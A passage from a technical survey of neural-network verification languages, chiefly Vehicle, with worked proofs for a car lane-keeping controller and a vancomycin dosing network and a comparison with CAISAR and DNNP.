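normalise x = foreach i . (x ! i + 4) / 8
```

The property then refers to controller (normalise x), and the compiler calculates the last column. It also converts any counterexample back to metres.

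Vehicle closes the embedding gap only where a formula connects quantities in the world to the network's inputs. No such formula exists for camera images, and Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not easily applicable to vision or language. Even for the car, the proof assumes that the onboard software uses the same conversion as the specification. If the software divided by 10 instead of 8, the network would receive different inputs and the proof would no longer apply. Loading the conversion from a shared file reduces this risk. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) do this for a network that chooses drug doses, so the specification uses the same statistics as training.

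### A car that stays on the road

The requirement on the car's controller concerns a single decision, but it is meant to keep the car on the road for the whole journey. Proving that it does so requires reasoning about the wind, the sensor and the car's motion, which a neural network verifier cannot handle. In the first paper on *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) wrote this proof in Agda, the theorem prover that Roy and colleagues also used for VNN-LIB 2.0.

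The car starts at rest in the centre, without wind. At each time step, its position changes by its sideways velocity plus the wind, and the controller then adjusts the velocity. The wind changes by at most 1 per step, and the sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. The proof can use induction over the steps.

1. Suppose the car has been on the road so far, so its position was never more than 3 metres from the centre. All readings were then within 3.25 metres, and the requirement on the controller applies.
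2. Without a new action or a change of wind, the car would repeat its last movement. Its next position is therefore 2·(current position) − (previous position) + y + (change in wind).
3. By the requirement, y equals (previous reading) − 2·(current reading), with an error of less than 1.25.
4. After substituting this for y, the positions cancel. What remains is one sensor error, twice another sensor error, the controller's error and the change in wind.
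5. The next position is therefore less than 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, so the car is still on the road.

The first movement is at most 1 metre, which starts the induction. The result holds for any number of steps.

Marabou verified the requirement for a network with more than 20,000 nodes, whereas earlier proofs inside theorem provers had covered networks of 10 or 20 nodes. However, Daggitt and colleagues admit that their network is much larger than the task needs. The formula (previous reading) − 2·(current reading) would satisfy the requirement without any network. The example therefore demonstrates the link between the two proofs but was not a difficult verification problem.

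To create that link, Vehicle exports the specification to Agda. The exported file treats the controller as an unknown function and states the verified requirement as a fact about it. When somebody edits the proof, Agda retrieves the stored result from Vehicle instead of repeating the verification, which could take hours. The stored result includes a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file. If somebody retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and the Agda proof fails until a verifier has checked the new version.

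### Safe doses of an antibiotic

In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) extended the export to three more theorem provers (Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra). They proved in each one that the car is safe, then used Rocq for a problem that involves calculus.

The network chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood is too high. It receives the current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. In a simple model of the body, a dose D raises the concentration after time t by

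D·ka / (V·(ka − ke)) · (exp(−ke·t) − exp(−ka·t)),

where V is the blood volume, ka describes how fast the body absorbs the drug, and ke how fast it eliminates it. This is a nonlinear function of time. But the peak always occurs at the same time after a dose, so its height is a fixed multiple of D. For ka = 3.5 and ke = 4.5, two values that appear in the paper's example, the peak is about 0.32·D/V.

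The network therefore only has to satisfy a linear inequality, namely that

(current concentration) + 0.32·(chosen dose)/V ≤ safe limit

for every permitted patient state. The rest of the proof is in Rocq. It assumes that the next dose never comes before the previous one has reached its peak, so the concentration from earlier doses can only fall. By induction, the total stays below the limit after any number of doses. The proof has about 1,200 lines, some of which check the rounded values that replace the exponentials in the specification.

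Marabou verified a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 nodes for particular values of ka, ke and V. The Rocq argument covers all positive values with ka ≠ ke, so a patient with different values needs only a new verification run. The property only prevents overdoses, so a network that never gives any drug would also satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues point out that more accurate models of vancomycin divide the body into several compartments.

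In both examples, the theorem prover relies on Vehicle and the verifier, because it does not check the network itself. An error in either could make it accept a false theorem. Daggitt and colleagues argue that representing trained networks inside the theorem prover is impractical, since earlier attempts supported only three kinds of operation and scaled poorly. A better solution may be for verifiers to output proofs that another program can check. Marabou can already do this for some networks, and Cordeiro and colleagues describe a checker in Imandra that uses exact arithmetic, which makes it slower. Vehicle does not yet use such proofs.

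### One specification for training and verification

A network trained only on data often violates the property that is later to be proved. Vehicle can therefore also compile a property into a loss function, a number to be minimized during training. This method, called differentiable logic, measures how badly a formula fails, much as the score in signal temporal logic measures how firmly a formula holds. In DL2, one of several versions Vehicle offers, the loss for a ≤ b is max(a − b, 0), and the losses of statements joined by "and" are added.

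Suppose the running example's output should stay at or below 0.9 when x2 is at most 0.5. At the input (1, 0.5), the output is 1 and the loss is 0.1. At (0.3, 0.4), the output is 0.7 and the loss is 0. Training adds the loss to the usual penalty for wrong answers and adjusts the weights to reduce the sum.

The network may still violate the property after training. A verifier considers every input, but training can only calculate the loss at a finite number of them. In the example, the violations cover 5.75 per cent of the input box, and 50 random inputs would miss them all about once in 20 attempts. Training may also leave a small violation if removing it would reduce accuracy too much. Daggitt and colleagues describe guaranteeing that a network satisfies its specification after this kind of training as an open problem. SMiLE provides this guarantee, but for a narrower class of properties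 and networks.

The training objective and the verified formula may also differ because people wrote them separately. Cordeiro and colleagues report that earlier work found such discrepancies even for simple robustness. Deriving both from a single specification removes this cause. According to Daggitt and colleagues (2024), proofs in Agda show that the loss function and the queries are equivalent "in some general sense". However, the later paper on the compiler leaves a full formal proof of its algorithm to future work.

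There is little published evidence that the loss helps. The vancomycin network was trained with the loss and passed verification, but it was not compared with a network trained on the same data without the loss.

### CAISAR and DNNP

CAISAR builds on WhyML, a language for specifying and verifying ordinary software, and adds vectors, networks and data sets. Cordeiro and colleagues show a specification that names a network file and a data file, sets ε to 0.01, and states the goal that the network be robust at every example in the data file. CAISAR translates such a goal into queries.

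CAISAR's main advantage is its choice of verifiers. It can send one specification to many of them, and several can work together on it, whereas the published Vehicle proofs all rely on Marabou. A disadvantage is that WhyML's types do not contain sizes, so the robustness example has to state as a logical condition that the changed input is as long as the original. Vehicle checks this before verification starts.

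DNNP is the specification language of DNNV, a Python framework that connects to several verifiers. Cordeiro and colleagues describe it as lacking quantifiers and strong typing. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey make the milder criticism that users of DNNV and CAISAR cannot place quantifiers freely.

The following table uses descriptions from 2024 to 2026, so newer releases may differ. A dash means that they do not cover the feature.

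| Feature | Vehicle | CAISAR | DNNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on | its own functional language | WhyML | Python |
| Quantifiers | yes, but no alternation | yes, with restrictions | absent or restricted |
| Sizes checked as types | yes | no | no |
| Several networks in one property | yes | disputed | no |
| Link to data sets | yes | yes | – |
| Inputs in real units | if the compiler can undo the conversion | restricted | restricted |
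| Verifiers | Marabou | many, also in combination | several |
| Training loss | yes | no | no |
| Export to theorem provers | Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL, Imandra | no | – |

The entry is disputed because two papers that share an author conflict. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey write that specifications in the existing languages can contain only one application of one network. Cordeiro and colleagues write that CAISAR can handle several networks. Their account of CAISAR is probably more reliable, since they include two of its developers.

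### Languages and the verifiers beneath them

One objection to these languages is that they make it easy to write properties that no verifier can prove. Global robustness takes 14 lines in Vehicle, and changing the sizes in that specification makes it apply to an image classifier. The compiler would translate this in seconds, but the verifier might never finish. A short specification could therefore mislead readers about what can be verified.

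Vehicle's designers, Daggitt and colleagues, accept part of this. They emphasise that Vehicle's purpose is to make properties easier to write and read, and that it does not enlarge the class of properties Marabou can verify. If a specification contains alternating quantifiers or a nonlinear condition that Marabou does not support, Vehicle reports an error and explains which part caused it. The explanation is useful because some specifications have more than 300 lines.

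They also argue that a language should not copy the limits of current verifiers, since users would then lose properties that could be compiled. For example, removing user variables allows real units without any change to the verifier. This approach has been less successful so far for nonlinear conditions. Vehicle's language supports them, but according to the 2026 paper, Vehicle cannot use the existing nonlinear verifiers until they accept VNN-LIB 2.0.

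The reply is convincing only for properties that a verifier cannot accept. A type checker can detect an alternating quantifier, but it cannot predict whether a proof will take a second or a month. The two controller proofs avoid this problem by leaving little to the verifier. In each, the theorem prover handles time, motion and calculus, and the verifier only checks that the network satisfies linear inequalities on a single run. People who understood the system had to find these inequalities, and neither language automates that step.
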